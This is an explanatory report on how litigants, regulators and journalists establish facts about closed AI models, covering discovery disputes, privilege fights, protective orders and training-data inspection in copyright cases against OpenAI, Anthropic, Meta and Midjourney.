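# How outsiders establish facts about closed AI models in lawsuits, investigations and the press

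## What is hidden about a closed model, and who has to prove what?

A closed model is an AI model that outsiders can use only through the developer's product or programming interface. They can send it a prompt and read the reply, but they cannot see its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable models in this form. Outsiders still need facts about these models when, for example, authors sue over books they believe a developer copied, or regulators ask whether a safeguard worked. Most of the evidence on such questions is on the developer's computers.

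Developers volunteer little information about their closed models, and lately less than before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale of openness. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from rewritten criteria and the addition of new companies, but some firms did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, training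 code or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### What the developer holds

The weights are the model itself, so anyone who has them can run it, test it as often as they like and examine its internal computations. The training data are the texts, images and other records the model learned from. Output logs are the developer's records of real users' prompts and the model's replies. Internal test results include measurements the company never published, and staff messages can show who knew of a result and when.

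Developers also decide whether to keep earlier versions of their models. A product's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes, so the version that gave a disputed answer may no longer be publicly available by the time anyone sues. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a hypothetical publisher whose articles a model reproduces. The developer replies that the model only predicted common journalistic phrasing. The publisher could answer by querying models of similar size released before and after each article appeared. If only the later models can produce the text, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. But the publisher can't make this comparison if the developer has retired the older models and will not run them again.

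Besides documents and data, Cen and colleagues count expertise, computing power and infrastructure among the developer's advantages, because a claimant who wins the right to search a training set still needs the people and machines to do it. They argue that one form of access can often substitute for another. For instance, limited access to a model is more useful when the claimant also has good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests.

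### Five kinds of disputed fact

Disputes about closed models turn on five kinds of fact, each with its own best evidence.

| Disputed fact | Most direct evidence | What outsiders usually have instead |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was trained on | The training data, with records of how staff acquired and filtered them | Passages the model reproduces, and statistical tests on its outputs |
| What the model is: its size, version and ancestry | The weights and the training records | Indirect clues in its outputs |
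| How the model behaves | Tests on the exact version in dispute, and output logs | Tests on whichever version is public now, and conversations that users saved |
| What the company knew and did | Dated staff messages, internal test results, testimony under oath | Leaks, former employees, the company's own reports |
| Whether a public statement was true | The exact wording, set against the evidence for whatever it asserts | The wording, and outside tests |

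Evidence that establishes one kind of fact about a closed model seldom establishes another. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on choices engineers make elsewhere in the process. An auditor with a complete list of the data would therefore still not know how the finished model behaves. Testing the model's behaviour, in turn, cannot show what the developer intended, which matters because much of US law makes culpability depend on intent.

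The truth of a public statement is the hardest of the five to establish because it usually depends on several of the others. A safety claim, meaning a developer's public statement about a model's behaviour, its safeguards or how it was tested and monitored, can involve several of them at once. Suppose a company announces that it tested a model for dangerous advice before release and that its filter blocks nearly all requests for such advice. Dated records would show whether the testing took place. How well the filter worked is a question about behaviour, so answering it requires tests on the version in use at the time. If the filter turns out to have let many of these requests through, only messages or testimony are likely to show whether the people who approved the announcement knew.

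### How the facts come out

Facts about closed models become public in four ways: a legal order compels their disclosure, an outsider infers them by testing, an insider leaks them, or the company volunteers them.

In a US lawsuit, parties compel disclosure mainly through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony. Discovery can extend to source code. In 2016 a federal court ordered disclosure of the source code of FST, a forensic program for interpreting DNA evidence. According to Cen and colleagues, an audit of the code revealed that the program left out weakly informative locations in the genome, which neither the documentation nor the published method had made apparent. Later work showed that the omission led the program to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

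Outsiders can test a model without a court order. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access includes its weights and internal computations. Cen and Alur compare the black-box tester to someone who can crash a car but not take it apart. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes intermediate "grey-box" access, in which testers see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output, and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data and the company's own evaluations. The New York Times used black-box testing to induce a model to reproduce a set of its articles, which it attached to its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies answer that training is fair use because models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The court had not ruled on that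 defence by mid-November 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

Researchers disagree about how much a black-box result proves. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because the results come from the system at issue, and they call those results guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues are more doubtful, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and their findings depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The guarantee seems too strong. A recorded output is good evidence that a particular version gave that reply to that prompt, but it is weaker evidence for broader claims about other prompts, other versions or the model's general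 tendencies.

Leaks can expose decisions that no outsider knew to ask about. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur note that Facebook detected the problem in 2019, but the public learned of it only from a whistleblower in 2021. Outsiders can't be sure a leak is complete, because the insider picks the documents.

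Companies also choose what to reveal when they volunteer information. X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system, which showed that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. It did not publish the trained weights, so nobody could work out exactly how the system would rank a given post. AI developers commonly publish test results for new models, but Wan and colleagues found that many give too little detail for others to reproduce the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

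### Burdens, standards and what counts as established

The party with the burden of proof, ordinarily the plaintiff in a civil suit, loses if the evidence leaves a question undecided. A verdict for a developer accused of making a false safety claim therefore means that the plaintiff failed to prove the case, not that the claim was proved true.

How much proof the law requires depends on the type of case and its stage. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, needs only plausible allegations. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), excerpted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, the US Supreme Court required facts from which a judge could reasonably infer liability. Those facts must show more than a sheer possibility of wrongdoing, but the Court said this is not a "probability requirement". The judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true. At a civil trial, the claim must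 be "more probably true than not true", according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *1.6 Burden of Proof*. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts generally decline to express as a number.

These stages are easy to confuse in news reports. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the plaintiffs allege that an algorithm overrode physicians and led the insurer to deny care to elderly patients. UnitedHealth says the tool only guided physicians. The court has let claims for breach of contract go forward, which means the allegations would amount to a breach if they were true, but that ruling did not decide what the algorithm did.

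A company's admission is stronger than an allegation, but it often establishes less than it first appears to. Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that it discriminated against them in handling their insurance claims. State Farm admitted using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but it maintains that employees handled claims at their own discretion. The parties now agree that the tools exist, but still dispute what role they played and whether any discrimination occurred.

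A settlement does not decide any disputed fact, however large the payment. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by book authors, for $1.5 billion. A defendant may pay that much because it expects to lose, or because it cannot tolerate even a small chance of a far larger award. Establishing a disputed fact requires a finding, in which a judge or jury weighs the evidence and resolves the question under the standard of proof that applies. An order to produce evidence is not a finding either. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that the court in the OpenAI copyright litigation ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT logs because it considered them relevant and the burden proportionate, not because it had found that they showed copying.

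### Error rates and the civil standard

Scientists usually report how often a method is wrong. They start from a null hypothesis, a default assumption like "this book was not in the training data", and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. A test's false positive rate is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and its power is how often it rejects one that is false. Cen and Alur liken the null hypothesis to a legal presumption: if an auditor presumes that a model complies with a rule, the burden of proof falls on whoever says it does not.

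A false positive rate of 5% does not make a positive result 95% certain. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges produced jointly with the Federal Judicial Center, collects examples of this kind of mistake, including a plaintiff's claim that a p-value of 0.15 "represents 85% certainty" and so met the civil standard of proof. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

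Some invented figures show the size of the gap. Suppose a test flags 80% of texts that were in a model's training data and 5% of texts that were not. If π is the share of all tested texts that were in the data, the chance that a flagged text really was there is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)).

If half of 1,000 texts were in the data, the test flags 400 correctly and 25 wrongly, so a flag is right 94% of the time. If only 20 of the 1,000 were in the data, it flags 16 correctly and 49 wrongly, so a flag is right about a quarter of the time. On its own, the same test would satisfy "more probably true than not" in the first case and fall well short in the second. A flag is more likely right than wrong only when π, the share of texts that were in the data, is above about 6%. Litigants will disagree about π, and the National Academies observe that courts have rarely seen this style of calculation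 outside parentage testing and DNA-mixture software. A jury also weighs the test together with all the other evidence.

Ruling out chance does not establish the cause. In *Mapes Casino v. Maryland Casualty* (1968), a casino showed that its craps tables had kept 6% of the money over 18 months when it expected 20%. Something was plainly wrong, but the court would not conclude that the suspected employees were responsible, because other kinds of cheating could explain the loss. Similarly, when a model reproduces a news article, the developer may have copied the publisher's website or picked up the text from one of the many pages that quoted it.

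### Why it matters that the parties are opponents

Each side in a lawsuit normally hires its own experts, who choose what to test. If two experts disagree and both used sound methods, the judge may admit both and let the jury decide between them, according to the National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025), a chapter of the same manual. Tests that nobody shows the court therefore matter. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in its first ten tosses, but over a few thousand tosses a run of ten heads is likely. Similarly, a claimant who sends thousands of prompts and files only the worst replies can prove that the model can give such replies, but to judge how often it does, the court needs to know how many prompts the claimant tried. Developers can mislead in the opposite direction with a test too small or too easy to find the problem. The National Academies advise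 describing the result as inconclusive rather than negative when such a test finds nothing.

The party that holds the evidence also has the most reason to disclose little of it. Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which a claimant must justify a request for access with information that only access would provide. They call the result the "privatization of proof". They report that in 21 of 24 disputes over TrueAllele, another DNA program, courts declined to order disclosure of the source code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court held that published descriptions and validation studies gave the defence enough to work with. A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies in question. The defence in *Pickett* could also point to the flaw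 that auditors had already found in FST, an advantage most challengers lack. Because all 24 disputes concerned DNA software, the refusal rate is a poor guide to how a civil court would treat a request for a chatbot developer's records.

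## What can a court make a developer hand over?

The Catch-22 that hampered challengers in the DNA-software disputes is weaker in US civil suits, where a claimant can obtain evidence before proving anything. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta over the books it used to train its Llama models. They asked for the datasets Meta had used for fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training on bulk text. eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025) reports that Meta denied these datasets consisted of the authors' works, and that the judge found an engineer's testimony "ambiguous". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the authors could not prove what was in the datasets "because they don't have them". They only had to show that the request was worthwhile, and the court granted it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*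 (2025) reports that the judge did not require Meta to produce the raw data, which were too large.

### Requests, questions and witnesses

During discovery in US federal courts, a party can use Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to ask its opponent to produce documents and data, or to let experts inspect and test them. The rule covers whatever is in the opponent's "possession, custody, or control". In practice, the two sides negotiate search terms and a list of custodians, the people whose files the company will search. If a key employee is not on the list, the company may never produce that person's messages.

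A developer can easily dispute that it controls messages about work that employees send from personal accounts. The New York Times asked for direct messages that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had sent on X. OpenAI replied that it did not control them because California law forbids employers from requesting access to employees' social media accounts. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang still ordered partial production, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*.

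Rule 33 covers interrogatories, written questions that the other side must answer under oath. They suit plain facts, such as which datasets went into which model, but lawyers draft the answers, and a vague question gets a narrow reply. The two sides may disagree even about what a product's name covers. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics sent it interrogatories and document requests about "Claude". Anthropic objected that the publishers' definition of the name included irrelevant technologies, and that the publishers wanted material from as early as 2020, before the company existed. The judge had to settle the definition before discovery could go ahead, and the order included some unreleased versions in it (Van Keulen, 2024).

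Under Rule 30(b)(6), a claimant lists topics and the company picks someone to testify about them on its behalf. The witness must learn what the company knows about those topics, including matters they weren't involved in. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang found that OpenAI's witness on its output logs had not prepared properly, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Claimants can also question named individuals, including senior executives. In August 2026, a judge refused to excuse Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, from a deposition (testimony under oath before trial) in the copyright cases against the company, according to Mealey's *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Cases* (2026).

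If a company refuses a request or gives an evasive answer, the claimant can ask the court to order a proper response. A magistrate judge, who handles pre-trial matters, usually decides. The district judge in charge of the case can overturn that decision only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

### Relevance, burden and trade secrets

Rule 26 limits all of these requests to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how far the evidence would help resolve the dispute, and whether its likely benefit outweighs the cost. In a suit about a closed model, unequal access to the information usually favours the claimant. Relevance is in principle easy to show, because a document need not prove anything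 by itself.

A court can make a developer hand over only material that is relevant to the claims the plaintiff has made. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists asked Midjourney, an image-generation company, for every dataset it had used in training. Midjourney offered only those sourced from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes collections of image links and captions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Midjourney in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), so the artists could not get a full list of the company's training data through discovery.

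Claimants sometimes try to widen a case after learning something new. The music publishers suing Anthropic asked for records of its use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to acquire books containing their lyrics. Their complaint did not yet specifically cover BitTorrent, but they had asked permission to amend it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted part of the request and postponed the rest in *Order Granting in Part and Deferring in Part Discovery Dispute* (2025). A request can also fail because it comes too late. Thirty-five days before discovery closed in *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs asked for Meta documents covering another year and a half. The same court objected that they should have raised the date range much sooner.

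The same limits apply when a developer requests discovery. OpenAI asked for material that authors had produced in their case against Meta, and a judge refused because he could not see why OpenAI needed so much of it, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*.

Trade secrets are not automatically exempt. A judge can order production and issue a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Debevoise describes a January 2025 order to produce a full GPT-4 training dataset under a security protocol, and OpenAI has let plaintiffs' experts search training data in a secure room in San Francisco. However, sensitivity adds to the burden that courts weigh in the proportionality test, and this has helped developers win disputes over source code.

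In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. Elon Musk's companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of unlawfully shutting their chatbot, Grok, out of the iPhone, which both defendants deny. Musk's companies wanted the code to show that Apple could have integrated several chatbots. OpenAI replied that it had already produced the technical details of the relevant interfaces, and it offered to give up any argument that its code made integration infeasible. The court found the code irrelevant, and added that anyone seeking such sensitive material must first try to get the information another way.

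### What documents showed that tests could not

Company records can reveal where training data came from, which a model's outputs rarely do. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling on fair use recounts that Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in early 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site in 2022. An outsider testing Claude might have found signs that it had been trained on a particular book, but could not have learned where Anthropic got its copies.

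Anthropic argued that the downloads were lawful because they served training. Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but he did not extend that ruling to the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a permanent library, and he sent that issue to trial. The parties settled before the trial.

The downloads do not show which models were trained on the files. Anthropic says it trained only early research models, and no publicly available Claude model, on text from the pirate collections at issue in *Bartz*, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). Checking this claim would require training records for each model as well as proof of the downloads.

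Meta publishes Llama's weights, which gave the writers suing Meta in *Kadrey* an advantage that people suing over closed models lack. They still needed discovery to find out how Meta got the books and who approved their use. Court filings made public in early 2025 included a message in which Meta engineer Nikolay Bashlykov wrote that torrenting from a corporate laptop didn't feel right. Torrenting is downloading through BitTorrent, which usually also uploads pieces of the file to other users. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria recounted that Meta decided to train on LibGen books after its attempts to license books failed and the question had been escalated to Zuckerberg.

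Even with those facts, the authors lost their main claim. Meta argued fair use, and Chhabria ruled for it on training because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The messages were good evidence of what Meta's staff did and thought, but the ruling depended on market harm. In November 2025 he reminded the authors' lawyers that they had lost on training and that only a claim over Meta's alleged distribution of the works remained, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025).

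### Privilege and the deleted book datasets

Attorney-client privilege can allow a developer to withhold a relevant document. District Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, applied the usual definition, under which the privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, and a company can't shield a business discussion by calling it legal. In October 2025 Wang rejected OpenAI's privilege claims over most of a group of Slack messages and emails. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that these communications concerned OpenAI's training process, its deletion of LibGen material and its plans to collect more books.

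The hardest dispute was over why OpenAI had deleted that material. According to Stein's opinion, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024, its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". The authors wanted to test that explanation, because a company that deleted files for fear of being sued may have known that its copying was unlawful.

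In January 2025 the authors questioned OpenAI's designated witness, Michael Trinh, one of its in-house lawyers. He said that lawyers had taken part in the deletion decision, and OpenAI's counsel then told him to answer no more questions about it. In June OpenAI tried to withdraw the letters that gave non-use as the reason for the deletion. It told the authors that it would not put forward any non-privileged reason. When they questioned Trinh again in July, he named people involved but, on counsel's instructions, would not discuss even non-privileged facts about the reasons.

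Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its privilege. In her view, it had disclosed one reason while hiding the others, kept changing its position, and put its good faith in issue by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that she had read a sample of the communications privately and thought they were probably relevant to wilfulness. But she rejected the authors' argument that the crime-fraud exception applied. The exception removes the privilege from communications meant to further or conceal a crime or fraud, and OpenAI's took place years after the downloads.

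Stein set the waiver aside in February 2026. He found that OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying it had stopped using the datasets, because that statement revealed no legal advice. He also found that the company had not really changed its position on privilege, although he called one of its later statements "inartful" and said the instruction that stopped Trinh from giving non-privileged facts was improper. On wilfulness, he said that OpenAI would open its lawyers' advice to inspection if it claimed to have believed that the copying was legal, but not if it only denied the accusation, which the authors have to prove.

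To keep its privilege, OpenAI had to give up any defence based on a good-faith belief that its copying was legal. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce the award to $200 per infringement. OpenAI can still use other facts to dispute wilfulness, and it relies on fair use. It also recovered versions of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. The authors can now examine much of what OpenAI deleted, but that doesn't tell them why OpenAI deleted it.

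A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation, which can keep a claimant's testing from the developer. Disney and other studios are suing Midjourney over images of their characters, and Midjourney asked for every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried before filing, including those that produced nothing useful. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling that the unused prompts were protected. The court thought they mattered little next to tens of millions of subscriber prompts, which the parties planned to sample, and it left Midjourney free to look for the studios' prompts in its own records. Tushnet worries that the ruling makes it harder to establish how difficult it was to get an infringing image. A developer with full logs is better placed than most defendants to work this out from its own records.

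### The president's journal

In January 2026 the plaintiffs suing OpenAI for copyright infringement learned that its president, Greg Brockman, kept a notebook about his work. Excerpts had become public in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In one, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he wrote that if the company soon adopted a for-profit structure after saying it was committed to the non-profit, "then it was a lie". Susman Godfrey's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), a letter to the court from the plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the entries showed a commercial purpose, which counts against fair use. It also argued that OpenAI must have control of the notebook, because it had already been produced in Musk's case.

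OpenAI called the request unwarranted and a "severe invasion of privacy", according to *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation* (Atkins, 2026). Wang granted the request for portions of the journal in March 2026 and promised a fuller explanation later, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The public excerpts are about money and corporate structure. They may help the plaintiffs show that OpenAI's leaders had commercial motives, but they don't indicate which works the company copied.

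### Has any court ordered a developer to hand over weights?

No court is publicly known to have ordered a developer to produce a closed model's weights or open them to inspection, though a sealed order or private agreement could exist. One order in *Disney v. Midjourney* mentions weights, but it required the studios, not Midjourney, to produce documents. These had to be "sufficient to show" the studios' own work on AI image and video generators for consumers, including training datasets, data sources or model weights.

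Plaintiffs have tended to ask developers for "models" in general, which leaves unclear whether they wanted weights, documents or a way to run tests. In December 2024 OpenAI told a federal court in California that a request from authors for all the models it used to train ChatGPT was unduly burdensome, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Limit 'Models' It Must Produce in Copyright Case* (2024).

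The New York Times negotiated for access through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI capped the number of queries and wanted to charge retail prices for more, as Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024) recounts. Such a cap limits what testing can find. If a model reproduces an article in one of every 10,000 attempts, a tester with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 queries.

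If a judge applied the Texas court's reasoning about source code to a request for weights, the claimant would probably have to explain why interface access and documents were not enough. That would be difficult in a dispute over a reply the model gave to an ordinary user, since an expert can try to reproduce it through the interface. The claimant would have a stronger case if a filter hides what the model would otherwise output, or if the question is whether the model itself contains copies of protected works. Even then, the developer could offer to run the model with the filter off. It could also offer to run retired versions, if it still has their weights.

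### Developers who are not being sued

Rule 45 lets a party send a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, to someone outside the lawsuit. Courts are supposed to protect these outsiders from undue burden. In September 2026, authors and publishers suing Meta failed to get any evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic under this rule. Both companies were outsiders to that case, although one of the plaintiffs, the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*, had named them as defendants alongside Meta in its original complaint (Bloomberg Law, *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants*, 2026).

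The plaintiffs wanted to know how well the two companies' models write literary content, how the companies had tried to license books, and which torrent software and settings they had used. PayAuthors reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused all three requests. He was not persuaded that the abilities of other companies' models were relevant to Meta's fair-use defence. He found the licensing evidence irrelevant under Chhabria's earlier ruling in *Kadrey*, and said the plaintiffs' own expert could test how the torrent software worked. OpenAI said it had made only very limited use of pirate libraries in training, and that this was years ago.

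Hixson's point about licensing depends on one judge's view of the copyright market, so a court elsewhere could disagree. His other reasons would apply more widely. For example, a claimant who accuses one developer of weak safety testing might seek its rivals' private records to show that they tested more thoroughly. The rivals could answer that those records have no clear link to the defendant's conduct, and that the claimant can use what they have published.

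### England and Germany

English courts also require parties to disclose documents, including ones that harm their own case. In the specialist business courts, a party must hand over adverse documents it knows about even if nobody asks for them. Wider searches depend on the issues the judge approves. Claimants normally cannot question a company's witnesses under oath before trial, so they have no routine equivalent of the Trinh depositions. A court can order someone outside the case to disclose documents if the documents are likely to matter and disclosure is necessary to decide the case fairly or save costs.

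Germany has no general discovery. Claimants must set out specific facts and offer evidence for them, and courts reject requests made merely in the hope of finding something. A judge can order a party or a third party to produce a document that one side has referred to, but the claimant usually needs to know that it exists. Copyright owners have a stronger right. If infringement is sufficiently probable, they can demand documents or an inspection, with measures to protect confidential information. If only the defendant knows the facts, courts can also require a detailed answer, and may treat the claimant's version as admitted if the defendant fails to give one.

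The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software, will give people injured by defective products more access to evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible will be able to ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court will have to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and take the protection of trade secrets into account.

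## How does inspection under a protective order work?

The two sides in a US lawsuit normally negotiate a protective order and ask the judge to approve it. In March 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on one with a group of authors who were suing them. Their *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) has several levels of secrecy, and the company that hands over a document chooses its level.

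### Who may read what

A document marked "Confidential" can go to the other side's lawyers and experts, and to employees who need it for the case. A company can mark a document "Attorneys' Eyes Only" if disclosing it would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder limits could not prevent. The opposing party's executives then can't see it, but its outside law firm, designated in-house lawyers and approved experts can. Source code has its own label. The side that receives a document can challenge its label, and if the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides.

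Licensing contracts and drafts get a stricter label that excludes in-house lawyers too. The New York Times accepted this rule in its own case, under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025). If an expert report cites such a contract, the newspaper's in-house lawyers can read the report only with the contract terms blacked out. A publisher that knew what its rivals had charged OpenAI could use the figures in its own negotiations.

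The Times could name up to five in-house lawyers to read "Attorneys' Eyes Only" documents, but none could have a role that would let them use the material in business or editorial decisions. The editorial restriction matters because the newspaper's reporters cover the companies it is suing. The order made an exception for the publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, and three other named people, who could see Microsoft's documents at this level, except those about licensing.

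Before lawyers in the authors' case can show an expert the more sensitive material, they must confirm that the expert has never been employed by the company that produced it and has never worked for or advised a direct competitor of that company. The order defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public, so a researcher who once spent a year at Google would fail this check. The authors' lawyers can still propose that researcher, but they must identify the person to OpenAI, explain the problem in writing and give the company ten days to object. Many of the people best qualified to examine a large model have worked for a company that builds one, so this rule could shrink the pool of experts considerably.

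Companies sometimes produce privileged documents by mistake. Under the protective order in the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI, the company can demand such a document back within seven days of noticing the error, if it explains why the document is privileged. The authors' lawyers must then return, lock away or destroy the document and any notes that reflect its contents. They can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce it, but they can't demand to know how carefully OpenAI checked its files.

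Recipients may use protected material only for the lawsuit in which it was produced. If another court demands it, they must notify the company that produced it, which can then object. Within 60 days after the case ends, they must return or destroy what they received, but they may keep confidential archival copies of filings, transcripts and expert reports. A judge can punish a deliberate breach as contempt of court.

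### Reading code and searching data

Source code has the tightest limits on copying. The authors' outside lawyers and up to three experts may read it only on a computer with no network connection, normally at the offices of the company or its lawyers. They must give five business days' notice and leave their phones and laptops outside, and the company may watch them from outside the room. Their notes can include the names of functions and variables but no lines of code. For court papers, they may request a reasonable number of printouts, with no more than 50 consecutive pages. They must move copies by hand or courier.

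Training data needs different rules because there is too much of it for anyone to read in full. The Times and other news organisations agreed on a procedure with Microsoft in March 2025, under the court's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). It covers data used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models, the only stages in which Microsoft says it took part. Inspectors show photo identification, sign a log and work on a secured laptop in a room Microsoft chooses. They can ask Microsoft to install software they have licensed, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. They can also arrange for searches to run day and night. *Dow Jones v Perplexity Source Code Protocol* (2026), from a publisher's suit against an AI search company, goes further by giving "Inspection Data" its own confidentiality label.

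Opponents' inspectors examining Microsoft's material may write down how many matches a search found, but they may not copy the matching text into their notes. To take an excerpt away, they must save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft then has seven business days to supply it or object. Microsoft therefore learns from each request which passages its opponents consider useful. An expert can report 10,000 matches, but anyone checking whether they are real copies or common phrases needs to see the excerpts or return to the inspection room.

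### The Times searches OpenAI's data

OpenAI made its training data available for inspection in a room in San Francisco. At a hearing in September 2024, the company said it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered to supply laptops in a closed environment, or "sandbox", where the plaintiffs could search the data. Magistrate Judge Wang asked why that would be more efficient than having OpenAI do it, but she ordered the company to set up the room. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a judge in California approved a similar arrangement for authors that autumn, with a computer cut off from the internet.

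In a July 2026 motion for sanctions against OpenAI, the Times and the other news organisations suing it (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say the inspection was disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week. They accuse OpenAI of refusing to install some software they had supplied in advance and of shutting down searches that were still running. Protocols like Microsoft's let a developer reject software on reasonable grounds, so whether a refusal was obstructive depends on which program the company rejected and why.

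On 14 November 2024 the plaintiffs lost search results and programs stored on one of the two virtual machines (software-based computers that run inside physical ones) OpenAI had given them. Their lawyers and experts had already spent more than 150 hours on the search, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, puts the loss at a week's worth of results. The plaintiffs said OpenAI's engineers had erased the material by accident. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names. The plaintiffs had to start again because, they told the court, they could not use the recovered files to work out where OpenAI had used their articles (Slashdot, *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in New York Times Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024).

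OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. It said the change had affected a drive meant only for temporary storage and denied that any files were permanently lost. Both sides agree that something went wrong on one machine but disagree about whose fault it was. The training data survived, so the plaintiffs could repeat their searches. In that respect, the accident did less damage than OpenAI's earlier deletion of Books1 and Books2.

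The plaintiffs then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. They now argue that the company could have run them from the start. If so, much of the work in San Francisco was unnecessary. According to their motion, OpenAI had already built tools to find their articles in its training data for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block the reproduction of copyrighted text. OpenAI told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool the plaintiffs had identified did not do what they asked for.

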